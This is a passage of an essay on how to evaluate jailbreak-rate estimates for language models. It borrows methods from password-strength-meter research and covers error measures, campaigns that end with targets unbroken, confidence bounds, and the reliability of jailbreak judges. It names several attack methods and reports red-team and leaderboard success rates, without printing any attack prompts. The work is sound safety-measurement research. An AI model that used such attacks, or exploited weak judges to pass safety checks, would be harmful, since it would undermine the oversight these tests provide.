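|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (3,062) | Neural network | 1,311 | 164 |
| Basic (3,062) | zxcvbn | 1,331 | 270 |
| Basic (3,062) | Yahoo | 1,900 | 984 |
| Complex (2,997) | Neural network | 1,826 | 115 |
| Complex (2,997) | zxcvbn | 1,853 | 231 |
| Complex (2,997) | Yahoo | 1,328 | 647 |

Of the three meters, Yahoo's made the fewest total errors on the Complex passwords but by far the largest number of unsafe errors, so a website that chose its meter by total errors would have picked the most dangerous one.

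Where the unsafe errors fall also matters. Attackers could guess 336 of the Basic passwords within 10,000 guesses, a number that may be feasible in an online attack. Zxcvbn overrated 84 of these passwords and the network 11, a much wider gap than in the totals.

An estimator can avoid unsafe errors by rating every password as weak, so safe errors need to be counted too. Melicher and colleagues therefore made the network more pessimistic by ignoring capital letters and dividing its guess numbers by 300, a factor they chose so that it would make about as many safe errors as zxcvbn. On the Basic set, the network made 1,147 safe errors and zxcvbn made 1,061, so the network made fewer unsafe errors while inconveniencing users only slightly more.

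Dividing every guess number by 300 leaves the order of the passwords unchanged, so Spearman's correlation would stay the same. Estimator A could be corrected with a similar adjustment, multiplying its rates by 100. But the developer could learn the right multiplier only from a real campaign, and would then need to test it on other deployments, because a multiplier fitted to five targets may be wrong for a sixth.

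The bins also make the count rather arbitrary. If a password's true guess number is 9,000 and the meter estimates 11,000, the estimate crosses a bin boundary and counts as an unsafe error. But if the true number is 11,000 and the meter estimates 90 million, both fall in the same bin and no error is counted. The ground truth probably favoured the network too, because whenever the larger network was the first of the five methods to guess a password, its guess number became the true one. Melicher and colleagues also caution that zxcvbn's dictionaries differed from the network's training data, so part of the gap may come from the data.

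### Scores of cracked and uncracked passwords

Exact guess numbers matter less in an offline attack, where the attacker makes billions of guesses and wants to crack as many passwords as possible. A useful meter gives low scores to the passwords that will fall and high scores to the rest. Wang and colleagues measured how well meters do this with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies the difference between two distributions:

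KL = ΣP(i) × log(P(i) / Q(i))

Here P(i) can be the share of cracked passwords that received score i, and Q(i) the share of uncracked passwords that did. The divergence is 0 if the two groups have the same distribution of scores, and it grows as the distributions become more different.

Suppose a meter rates 80% of the cracked passwords weak and 20% strong, and does the reverse for the uncracked ones. The divergence, using natural logarithms, is 0.83. It would still be 0.83 if the labels were swapped and the meter called most of the cracked passwords strong, so a tester can't use it to detect a meter that is consistently backwards. The divergence also becomes infinite if some score goes only to cracked passwords, as it would with a perfect meter, so in practice a tester has to smooth the numbers first.

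Precision avoids the backwards problem. Wang and colleagues proposed it for meters that sort passwords into categories such as weak, medium and strong, and it uses only the lowest and highest categories:

Precision = (cracked passwords rated lowest + uncracked passwords rated highest) / (all passwords with either rating)

Pereira, Ferreira and Mendes (2020), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Password Strength Meters using Off-The-Shelf Guessing Attacks*, attacked 60,000 leaked passwords with five guessing tools and compared the results with the ratings of 13 meters. The tools cracked a significant share of the passwords that the meters had rated strong, which is the more worrying kind of error.

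Leaving the middle categories out of the scoring can make a crude meter look excellent. Microsoft's meter rates passwords almost entirely by length. Anything under 8 characters is "very weak", and the top rating goes to passwords of more than 14 characters that use at least two character types. On the Dodonew passwords, it had a Precision of 0.998 against the strongest offline attack, although it was among the least accurate meters in the online tests. Every password of 8 to 14 characters fell into a middle category, so the meter was probably scored only on easy cases. A jailbreak estimator with a large "medium risk" category could get a high Precision in the same way.

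The dummy check exposes another weakness. If an attack cracks 95% of passwords, a meter that rates everything weak has a Precision of 0.95.

To account for the direction of errors, Wang and colleagues introduced a variant, PrecisionSecurity:

PrecisionSecurity = (0.8 × cracked passwords rated lowest + 0.2 × uncracked passwords rated highest) / (all passwords with either rating)

With these weights, rating a crackable password strong counts four times as much as rating an uncrackable one weak. Wang and colleagues took the 0.8 weight from common practice in risk management and say that a site can adjust it.

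PrecisionSecurity, however, also depends on how many of the passwords in a meter's two extreme categories are crackable. A flawless meter scores close to 0.8 if most of them are and close to 0.2 if most are not. Under a Markov attack on passwords from the hosting company 000webhost, a meter based on a Markov model had a Precision of 0.999 but a PrecisionSecurity of only 0.22. Zxcvbn made more errors, with a Precision of 0.94, but its PrecisionSecurity was 0.56. The Markov meter scored lower because nearly all the passwords in its extreme categories were strong ones that it had rated correctly. For both passwords and jailbreaks, it would be clearer to report the two error rates separately (the share of crackable passwords rated strong, and the share of uncrackable ones rated weak).

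### Why Wang and colleagues use several measures

Wang and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons, using 218.79 million passwords from seven English-language and seven Chinese sites. They tested 11 existing meters and their own Chinese version of zxcvbn on passwords from six of the sites, against two online and four offline attackers.

They used weighted Spearman correlation for the online attackers and allowed 10,000 guesses. One attacker knew the site's most popular passwords, and the other knew only which passwords are popular in general. The meter fuzzyPSM, which models how people modify old passwords to make new ones, was the most accurate against both.

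The offline results, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, had no such consistently best meter. The "best meter" in this table is the one with the highest average divergence across the six sites.

| Offline attack | Guesses | Best meter | Sites where it came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 10^12 | MultiPSM | 3 of 6 |
| Dictionary with mangling rules | 10^9 | zxcvbn | 1 of 6 |
| Markov model | 10^9 | Markov meter | 5 of 6 |
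| All three combined | Union of the above | MultiPSM | 3 of 6 |

Wang and colleagues expected the Markov meter to do best against the Markov attack, since both use the same method. MultiPSM combines a blocklist, a brute-force check and two Markov models, so it also resembles the combined attack. An estimator has an advantage whenever the ground truth comes from an attack that works in a similar way. If a tester scored an automated jailbreak estimate against a longer run of the same automated attack, a good result would be nearly as predictable as the Markov meter's.

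One of Wang and colleagues' two main reasons for using different measures is that the correct order of passwords is available only for popular ones. A password that appears once in a leak might be a near-copy of a common one or a random string. In their data, guessing models gave such passwords probabilities anywhere between 10^-47 and 10^-5. These passwords can't be ranked by popularity, so rank correlation has no benchmark in the range where offline attacks make most of their guesses.

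The other reason is that guess numbers depend on the attacker's method. John the Ripper reached "111222tianya" in 10 guesses using a wordlist from the Chinese site Tianya, while a Markov model trained on the same data took 83,120.

These are good reasons, but the experiment doesn't quite prove that no single measure could work. Wang and colleagues decided in advance to use weighted Spearman for online attacks and Kullback–Leibler divergence for offline ones, and they didn't try log error or a count of unsafe errors across all six attackers. The offline results do show that the best meter changes with the attacker even when the measure stays the same. Changing the measure can also change how well a meter ranks. The kind of neural network that made the fewest unsafe errors in the 2016 test had mediocre results in 2023, when Wang and colleagues scored it by divergence.

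The case for reporting more than one measure is at least as strong for jailbreaks as for passwords, because testers have no equivalent of a password popularity ranking. Nobody has leaked data for every deployed model showing how often attackers try each jailbreak prompt.

### Targets still unbroken at the cutoff

All these measures require a true value or outcome for each target, but a campaign provides only part of this information. More than half of the passwords in each of the three main sets that KoreLogic attacked were still uncracked after 10^14 guesses.

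The cutoff should be treated as a lower bound on the strength of an unbroken target. If a meter predicted that one of those passwords would fall after 10^9 guesses, it made a safe error of at least five powers of ten. If it predicted 10^20, the estimate is consistent with the campaign but could be far too high. A campaign can't reveal an unsafe error on a target it failed to break, so any count of unsafe errors is a minimum. The undercount is likely to be largest for the targets that look strongest.

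A tester can still check whether the estimator put many pairs of passwords in the right order. If an attack cracked one password at guess 10^6 and hadn't cracked another by guess 10^14, the first is weaker against that attack. If both survived, their order is unknown and the pair should not count. The score is the share of the remaining pairs that the estimator ordered correctly, and a random order scores about 0.5. Medical statisticians call this score the concordance index and use it for studies that end while some patients are still alive.

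Cutoffs that differ between targets reduce the number of usable pairs. A password still uncracked after 50 million guesses can't be ranked against one cracked at guess 10^9, because continuing the attack might have cracked it before or after that point.

Jailbreaks need more caution because success is partly random. Suppose the developer in the example makes 1,000 attempts on each deployment and gets typical results: 100 successes on deployment 1, 10 on deployment 2, one on deployment 3, and none on deployments 4 and 5. One success against none is too little evidence to conclude that deployment 3 is weaker than 4 or 5. If a deployment's true success rate were 1 in 1,000, there would still be about a 37% chance that all 1,000 independent attempts would fail. Deployments 4 and 5 are tied, so seven of the ten pairs have a clear order. Estimators A and B both get all seven right, and B's only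 mistake is in one of the three unclear pairs.

Plain Spearman correlation works badly on these results. If the tester gives deployments 4 and 5 a tied rank, then A, B and a perfect estimator all score 0.97. The perfect estimator scores below 1 because it ranks the two deployments differently, and the campaign was too short to confirm that difference. If the tester drops the two unbroken deployments, all three estimators score 1, but the score covers only the easiest targets. Weighted Spearman is less affected if the weights follow the success rate, since unbroken targets count for little, but for the same reason it can't test estimates of rare failures.

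Mean log error can't be computed when the observed rate is zero, because zero has no logarithm. The tester can instead use an upper confidence limit. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. An estimate above that limit is probably too high, but the campaign can't show whether an estimate far below it is accurate. A's bias would still be obvious from the other deployments, because A predicted one success on deployment 1 and there were 100.

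Kullback–Leibler divergence and Precision are easy to calculate on unfinished campaigns because they need only two groups, broken and unbroken. But their values depend heavily on when the attack stops. A longer attack moves passwords from unbroken to broken, which changes a meter's score even though the meter is the same. If the attacker made no guesses, a meter that rated every password strong would have perfect Precision. A developer could likewise make a jailbreak estimator look good by testing its "low risk" labels with a short campaign, so Precision means little without the number of attempts.

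### Choosing a measure for a decision

The share of correctly ordered pairs is the best measure for ranking models by how well they resist jailbreaks. It ignores a constant bias like A's, which doesn't affect a ranking, and it leaves out pairs whose order the campaign didn't settle. The tester should calculate it at several numbers of attempts, because the order of attacks and models can change as attempts increase. Similarly, the best password meter depends on how many guesses a site allows, so Wang and colleagues plotted the correlation over the whole range. Golla and Dürmuth had mainly reported weighted correlations at two points, the 1,000th and 10,000th passwords.

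When a release decision depends on a threshold, unsafe and safe errors should be counted at that threshold. With a limit of 1 in 2,000, an estimator can report a true rate of 1 in 10 as 1 in 100 without changing the decision, because the deployment fails either way. Reporting a true rate of 1 in 1,000 as 1 in 3,000 is a much smaller log error, but it would let an unsafe deployment pass. The developer also has to decide how many safe models it would hold back to avoid releasing one unsafe one. Wang and colleagues' ratio of four to one comes from general practice, and a model that could help with serious crimes may justify a much higher one. To show with 95% confidence that a deployment's rate is below 1 in 2,000, a tester needs about 6,000 independent attempts without a success.

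When an estimator is used to forecast harm at scale, the developer should compare the number of successful jailbreaks it predicts with the actual number, weighting each deployment by the attempts it receives. The comparison should use counts rather than logarithms, because log error treats a tenfold miss the same at every rate, even though most of the harm occurs where rates are high. Suppose an estimator is exact on deployments 2 to 5 but reports a rate of 1 in 100 for deployment 1, where the true rate is 1 in 10. Its mean log error is 0.2, half of B's. With a million attempts on each deployment, its forecast would omit 90,000 of the 111,110 successful jailbreaks, or 81%, while B's total would be exactly right.

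## What could serve as ground truth for a jailbreak rate

Every error measure for a password meter compares an estimate with a true value. Jailbreak testers first have to decide what that value is, because studies use the name "attack success rate" for several different quantities. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines when it makes sense to compare two of these rates. Its conditions for comparison also determine what could count as ground truth for a single rate.

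### The quantity behind a success rate

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that jailbreak studies often compare success rates that measure different things. Similarly, it would mean little to compare a 65% survival rate over two years on a new treatment with a 40% survival rate over three years on the old one.

One published study reported that an attack called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, while another attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, succeeded on 31%. The researchers drew 392 responses to each request for Generation Exploitation and scored the most promising one, but drew only one response per request for Greedy Coordinate Gradient. A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 responses, so the difference in the number of responses could explain much of the gap.

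Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 49 responses per request under each setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under all but the most random settings. The settings mattered mainly when a request counted as a success if any of its 49 responses succeeded. They also sent 160 unmodified requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a very random setting, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, but it used a different judge, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

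To pin down what a rate estimates, a tester has to fix four things:

- The success criterion, which defines the responses that count as undesirable.
- The request distribution, which is the population of harmful requests that the test's list is meant to represent.
- The conditions, which include the attack method and the attacker's knowledge, access and resources.
- The aggregation, which is the rule for combining single attempts into a result for each request.

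ASR@N then has a true value:

α = Pr(at least one of N responses meets the success criterion)

for a request drawn at random from the distribution. The ideal ground truth would be α itself. A test can miss it even with unlimited attempts, because the test uses a particular list of requests and a particular judge.

The list may include requests that a model is allowed to answer. Ten of the 160 requests were about political activities, and the list's creators considered answering them a violation of OpenAI's usage policy. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten against the policy and found that answering one would clearly violate it, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A model that answered all ten would score 100% on them but might have violated the policy only once.

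The judge adds its own error. If it recognises a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly accepts a share FPR of the failures, then for single attempts

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, two models each have a true jailbreak rate of 50%, and the judge classifies about 80% of each model's responses correctly. The measured rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge's error rates differ between the models. On the first, it catches 90% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly counts 30% of failures as successes. On the second, those figures are 76% and 16%. Knowing the judge's overall accuracy is therefore not enough to correct a measured rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) likewise treats the judge's accuracy as a separate problem from the choice of what to count.

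A jailbreak rate depends on how results are combined across prompt templates, as well as on the number of attempts. Suppose a tester tries two templates on 100 requests, and each template works on a different 30. The best single template has a success rate of 30%, but an attacker who can try both on each request has a rate of 60%. Researchers have used the name "Top-1" for both kinds of figure. If the tester picked the best template using the same 100 requests, its rate on new requests will probably be lower.

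### What a rate has to state

Checking an estimate against a ground truth is also a comparison, so the same conditions apply. Nobody can check a jailbreak rate unless its publisher states:

- the exact model version, its settings, any filters around it and the date of the test
- the source of the requests and the population they represent
- the attack, the attacker's access, and whether the tester tuned the attack on the same model or requests
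- the number of attempts per request, the budget and the stopping rule
- the aggregation, and whether the rate counts responses, requests or whole campaigns
- the written success criterion, the judge, and the judge's error rates on this model and attack
- the number of successes, the number of trials, and how far the trials are independent.

Publishers often leave out even the basic counts behind a rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reviewed nine public documents on advanced models and found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 gives both numbers, but only for prompts. It reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones, so a reader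 couldn't check the figure against a campaign that counted responses.

A complete log of attempts would solve several of these problems, since a checker could recompute the rate with another N or another judge. Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments partly because the existing logs were not detailed enough to do this.

### Where prompts differ from password guesses

Bonneau's *The science of guessing* models a password attacker as someone who can ask an oracle whether the password is x. In practice, the attacker hashes a guess and compares it with the stored hash. Jailbreak testers have no such oracle, so two of them can read the same response and disagree about whether the attack succeeded. If the model complied but its answer was wrong, one tester might record a success because the model didn't refuse, while another might record a failure because the answer was no use. Testers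 need to agree on the criterion before the campaign starts, or each will have a different ground truth for the same log.

A model's responses are partly random, so the ground truth for a request is a probability, and testers need repeated attempts to measure it. Chouldechova and colleagues saw small differences between identical attempts even with a setting that should have made the output deterministic, possibly because they had split the model across several graphics cards.

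The probability also changes when the developer updates the model. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, the AI safety organisation FAR.AI credits its own testing and disclosures with prompting fixes to OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A stolen password file, by contrast, stays the same while a cracker works on it, even if users change their passwords. A developer can freeze a model and its filters for a test, but an outside tester of a hosted model usually can't, so the results of a long campaign may come from a mixture of versions.

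**Enumeration.** A standard keyboard has 95 printable characters, so there are 95^8, or about 7 × 10^15, possible eight-character passwords. At the speed Ur and colleagues reached with a fast hash, one graphics card could try them all in about three weeks. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^10, or about 10^47, possible ten-token prompts. Trying them all at the same speed would take around 10^30 years, and a model takes far longer to answer a prompt than a computer takes to hash a password.

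Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, so the raw count overstates how hard it is for an attacker to find a jailbreak. But a tester who wants to prove that no ten-token jailbreak exists has to account for all of them.

Even a single prompt has too many possible responses to check them all. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) describes a search through a model's possible responses. When the search was extended to much less likely responses, the rate at which it found jailbreaks in Llama 3.1 8B rose from 12.5% to 31.25%. Ordinary sampling would have needed an impractical number of attempts to reach many of them.

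Password researchers can avoid running an attack if they know how common each password is. Bonneau estimated the best possible attacker's success from the frequencies of almost 70 million Yahoo passwords. This estimate doesn't depend on the tester's tools, which can affect results greatly. Bonneau describes a team that attacked an existing set of passwords 100 times more efficiently than an earlier researcher by choosing a better wordlist. Without a popularity ranking for jailbreak prompts, every measured jailbreak rate depends on the skill and tools of whoever ran the attack.

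### Which password attackers have a counterpart

Online password guessing resembles an attack on a hosted model whose operator can slow down or ban users. *Pushing on String*, an article on password policy, estimates that an online attack will make at most about 10^6 guesses per account, and that a credible offline attack will make at least about 10^14.

Limits on online attackers work differently for chatbots than for passwords, though. NIST's limit on failed logins protects an account however many people are guessing, but banning a chatbot user leaves the weakness in the model. The attacker can open another account and use everything learned from the earlier attempts. The operator also has to recognise an attack, whereas a login server can count wrong passwords. A tester imitating this attacker should therefore set a budget for the whole campaign, including replacement accounts, and keep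 the operator's filters and bans switched on.

Offline password guessing resembles an attack on a model with downloadable weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because no server limits the attempts. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing by the UK AI Security Institute, estimates that such models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. But an attacker with the weights can also retrain the model. Password guessing has no equivalent, since editing a stolen hash doesn't change which password the real website accepts. Chouldechova and colleagues leave out attacks that use weights or retraining because those attacks need a different set-up. A success rate for prompts alone may therefore be a poor measure of the danger from an open model.

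Attacks on models can also combine online and offline attempts. *Pushing on String* argues that strengthening a password from just over 10^6 guesses to just under 10^14 is wasted effort, because the weaker password already survives online attacks and the stronger one still falls to offline attacks. An attacker can develop prompts on a downloaded model with no limit on attempts, then send a few of them to a hosted model. (The prompts may not transfer well, just as a guesser trained on RockYou passwords did badly on Taobao's.) This attacker makes few online attempts but can make a huge number offline, so a single count of attempts would misdescribe the attack.

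Untargeted password guessing, also called trawling, tries the most common passwords against many accounts and gives up on the rest. Bonneau measures it by the share of accounts broken within a fixed number of guesses per account, which is close to ASR@N. The jailbreaking counterpart is an attacker who would accept an answer to any of many harmful requests. If each of 100 requests has an independent 1% chance of success, trying each one once gives this attacker a 63% chance of at least one success, compared with 1% for someone who makes one attempt at a particular request.

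The match is weaker when the requests aren't interchangeable. A spammer may not care which email account a guess opens, but someone who wants help with one crime has little use for help with another. Requests that are near-copies of each other also tend to succeed or fail together, so 100 of them give the attacker fewer than 100 independent chances.

Bonneau's work also shows how a few outliers can distort an average. More than twenty RockYou users appeared to have 128-bit random strings as passwords. These alone raise the average number of guesses needed per RockYou password to at least 2^106, which does not describe any practical attack. The average number of attempts needed to jailbreak a request has the same defect, since a single request that never succeeds makes it infinite.

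### Five candidates

None of the possible ground truths can test every kind of jailbreak estimate.

| Ground truth | Estimate it can test | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Every attack in a declared finite set | A forecast based on part of the set | Attacks outside the set |
| Brute-force sampling from a fixed distribution | The probability of a rare failure under that distribution | Other distributions of prompts |
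| A longer run of the same attack | A forecast from a shorter run | Whether real attackers resemble the attack |
| An expert campaign | An automated attack used as a stand-in for experts | Other experts and other requests |
| A record of real use | A forecast of jailbreaks after release | Successes that nobody detected |

The closest equivalent to a password guessing list is a finite set of permitted attacks that the tester writes down and runs in full, repeating each attack several times because responses vary. The set can be large, since five independent choices with 40 options each produce more than 10^8 attacks. The tester can then use the results to check estimates from a method that tries only a few thousand attacks.

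Exhaustive searches can also reveal what an attack misses. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) used brute force to find inputs that made GPT-2, an early language model, produce rare but harmless outputs. They then gave two automated attacks the same tasks, each known to have a solution. One attack solved 11.1% of them and the other 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, the attacks solved 30.6% and 9.5%. Failure by either attack would have been very weak evidence that a model was safe. Attacks have improved since 2023, so these percentages are out of date, but a tester could check a current attack the same way. The method favours weaknesses that brute force can find, and when there were too many possible inputs to try them all, Carlini and colleagues tried a random million.

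Brute-force sampling suits failures too rare for an ordinary test. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) drew 2^32 random inputs, about 4.3 billion, from each of eight distributions. They counted how often three small models produced particular tokens, and selected tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. They then tested how well estimators could predict these probabilities with only 2^16 runs of the model, about 65,000. The best estimators searched for inputs that made the token likely and corrected for the bias this introduced. Estimators that extrapolated from the model's internal activity did less well, but still beat plain sampling.

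Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q against the true probability p with

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The formula gives a score of 94.4 to an estimate 100 times too low and 3.6 to one 100 times too high (lower is better). It was chosen for other reasons, but it would suit jailbreak rates because it penalizes underestimates, which are the unsafe errors, much more heavily.

Their ground truth was rough for the rarest outputs, since an output with a probability of 10^-9 appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs. The inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, and each output was a single token. For jailbreaks, a tester could sample prompts from a second language model and have a judge score the full responses. This would give an accurate rate for that source of prompts and that judge, but it would not show that attackers write similar prompts.

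A longer run of the same attack can test a forecast such as Feng and colleagues', but not the choice of attack, which an expert campaign tests. The experts and the automated attack need the same model, requests, judge and budget, or any of these could explain a difference in their results. Even then, the experts' result is a lower bound on what attackers can do, because someone with more time or a new idea might succeed where they failed.

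Only a record of real use includes both the requests attackers choose and the operator's defences as they work in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues note that comparing success rates between topics, such as crime and adult content, becomes meaningful when the requests come from actual users. On a benchmark, one topic may have easier requests than another. But an operator's records are most likely to lack the most important attacks, the successful ones that no filter detected. A rate based on detected attacks can therefore be too low even if it covers millions of conversations.

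Outsiders can rarely get such records, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks on language models. Kaur compared two benchmarks against 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The benchmarks therefore don't resemble ordinary use, but they were never meant to, and the comparison didn't test whether they resemble real attacks.

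The expert campaign and the record of real use are the most relevant sources of ground truth for a release decision, but also the least precise. It makes sense to test an estimator on a finite set or a longer run first, because one that fails there can't be trusted to predict anything harder.

### What successes and failures prove

A single confirmed jailbreak proves that a model can produce the harmful response under the tested conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of simulated attacks an "existence proof". Confirmation matters because a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts will report about ten successes in 1,000 of them.

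One success doesn't prove that the rate is high. Kaur compares harm rates of 1% and 0.5% on a benchmark of 520 prompts. A 1% rate would produce about five harmful responses on average, and a 0.5% rate between two and three. Exactly one harmful response is nearly seven times as likely at 0.5% as at 1%, so it is evidence for the lower rate.

If every attempt fails, the tester can calculate an upper bound. With a true rate p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

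p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 1,000 attempts, this gives the 0.3% limit used earlier for unbroken deployments. Kaur gives limits of 0.57% for no successes in 520 prompts and 0.14% for none in 2,100.

The formula assumes independent attempts, and benchmark authors often write many versions of the same prompt. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a group of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation within groups. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 294 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.3% to roughly 1%. (Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends modelling the dependence directly.)

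The bound also applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. Suppose 1% of real attackers use a technique that always works, and the test doesn't include it. The test could then find no successes, however many attempts it made, even though the rate in real use would be at least 1%.

An expert campaign of 100 prompts counts as one trial, because the expert bases each prompt on the responses to earlier ones, so the prompts are not independent. After one failed campaign, the formula gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 95% on the share of similar campaigns that would succeed. After five failed campaigns by separate experts, the bound is still 45%. Such a limit can also be stated in dollars. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI reports finding no way to jailbreak Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol reliably for less than an estimated $14,000. This does not show what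 a different team, or the same team with a larger budget, would have found.

A failed campaign is more informative if the tester knows how often the same procedure breaks unsafe models. In Kaur's illustration, a procedure breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones, so one failure divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the procedure broke 90% of both kinds, a failure would provide no information, even though the procedure would break unsafe models just as often. A tester can measure the success rate against unsafe models by running the procedure on a reference model known to be unsafe. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed on them.

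## Human-labelled tests of the judges that decide whether a jailbreak succeeded

A password cracker can be almost certain that every success in the log is real. With a 128-bit hash, the chance that even one of 10^14 wrong guesses matches by accident is about 3 in 10^25. Jailbreak logs, which record a judge's verdicts, are much less reliable.

If testers use a campaign as ground truth, the judge's mistakes become part of it and can make an accurate estimate look wrong. The judge can also affect which attempts are made, because some automated attacks stop trying a request once it reports a success. A false report can therefore end the attack before it finds a real jailbreak. Testers can rejudge saved responses later, but that won't show whether further attempts would have succeeded.

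Researchers check judges by asking people to label the same responses, which gives two error rates. The false-positive rate is the share of failed attempts that the judge counts as successes, and the false-negative rate is the share of real successes that it misses.

### Three judges, one set of attacks

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, from October 2026, shows how much can depend on the judge. The study ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B) with the same 50 harmful requests, which gives 150 cases per attack. It used three judges:

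- Keyword matching, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success.
- A classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of responses.
- A language model, Qwen3-30B, following the instructions of StrongREJECT, a published scoring method. A refusal scores zero, and any other response gets a score for how specific and convincing it is.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Model judge |
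|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The low-resource language attack came first under two of the judges and last under the third. This may be because the model often just translated the request back into English, as it did in 31 of 50 Vicuna responses examined. Such a translation contains no refusal phrase but doesn't help anyone. The classifier was far more lenient than the model judge on this attack and far harsher on DeepInception, so strictness alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

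In a second experiment, Llama 2 7B answered each of the 50 requests 100 times without a jailbreak. Keyword matching found at least one success for 100% of the requests, the classifier for 80% and the model judge for 50%. Some of the supposed successes were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. One of the researchers read the responses and judged that about 42% of the requests had at least one success.

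That is closest to the model judge, but it was an informal reading with subjective criteria, and the study has no formal human labels. Its results show that keyword matching is often wrong, but not that the model judge is right. Qwen3-30B, the model judge, also helped write the persuasive prompts, which may have contributed to their high score.

### Judges compared with human labels

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested judges on 596 responses that people had already labelled. A dedicated classifier caught 97.4% of the real successes, but 16.5% of the successes it reported were false. Among the successes reported by three general-purpose language models, a similar or smaller share were false, but these models caught between 6% and 65% of the real ones. For every 100 real successes, the classifier would therefore report about 117, and the model that caught the fewest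 would report about 7.

The widest comparison of published judges, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, September 2026), tested six of them on two datasets. JailbreakQR has 400 responses, including refusals, from four older models under five attacks. Three people labelled each response as failed, partly successful or successful, and Mu counted partial successes as successes. JailMeter-Eva has 330 responses, excluding refusals, from GPT-4o mini under eight attacks, and its creators labelled 73 as successes. Five of the judges need a general-purpose language model to run, so Mu ran all five on the same one.

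JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, did best on both datasets. Its accuracy was 92.3% on JailbreakQR and 95.2% on JailMeter-Eva, with false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. StrongREJECT came second, with accuracies of 89.5% and 93.0%, and HarmBench's classifier came third. The team that built JADES also built JailbreakQR, so JADES might have done best there because the judge and the labels share an idea of what counts as success. Its result on JailMeter-Eva is more convincing because a rival team built that dataset.

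Accuracy is a poor measure of a judge on JailMeter-Eva because most of the attempts failed. A judge that labelled every attempt a failure would be right 77.9% of the time. JailbreakBench's judge was 85.5% accurate, but more than a third of the attempts it labelled successful had failed.

The dataset comes from *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026), which introduces a judge of the same name. The judge first extracts the parts of a response that are relevant to the request, then decides whether they amount to a complete answer. The last column of this table follows from the paper's other figures. According to the human labels, the true rate was 22%.

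| Judge | Accuracy | Real successes caught | Reported successes that were real | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailMeter | 97.3% | 94.5% | 93.2% | 22% |
| HarmBench classifier | 80.3% | 84.9% | 53.5% | 35% |
| StrongREJECT | 80.9% | 25.7% | 69.2% | 8% |
| JailbreakRadar | 29.1% | 98.6% | 23.6% | 92% |
| Refusal filter plus Llama Guard | 77.9% | 0% | none reported | 0% |

Like the dummy, the judge in the last row rejected every response, yet it was more accurate than some judges that caught most of the successes.

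StrongREJECT did far worse here than in Mu's test on the same dataset, probably because Huang and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o mini, while Mu used a newer Qwen model. When they ran it with the more capable GPT-5.1, it detected no successes. Their own judge's results also depended on the model. It detected only 5 of the 73 successes with a small Qwen model, and its accuracy fell to 91.2% with GPT-4o, a stronger model than GPT-4o mini. In Mu's test, JailMeter finished behind JADES, StrongREJECT and HarmBench on the dataset its own creators built. A judge's published accuracy therefore applies only when the judge is run with the same model.

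### FAR.AI's check of its own judge

Most of these datasets contain responses from old or small models. FAR.AI checked the judge for its 2026 leaderboard on responses from much newer models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. It scored each response three times: for compliance, for relevance to the request, and for how much of the expected harmful content it contained. A response counted as a success only if all three scores passed their thresholds.

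Five members of FAR.AI's testing team labelled 600 responses. Of these, 400 came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the judge had counted about half of those as successes. The other 200 were a random sample from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which the attacks had rarely broken. The judge's verdicts matched the final human labels on 89.0% of the 600 responses.

| Model | Failures counted as successes | Successes missed |
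|---|---|---|
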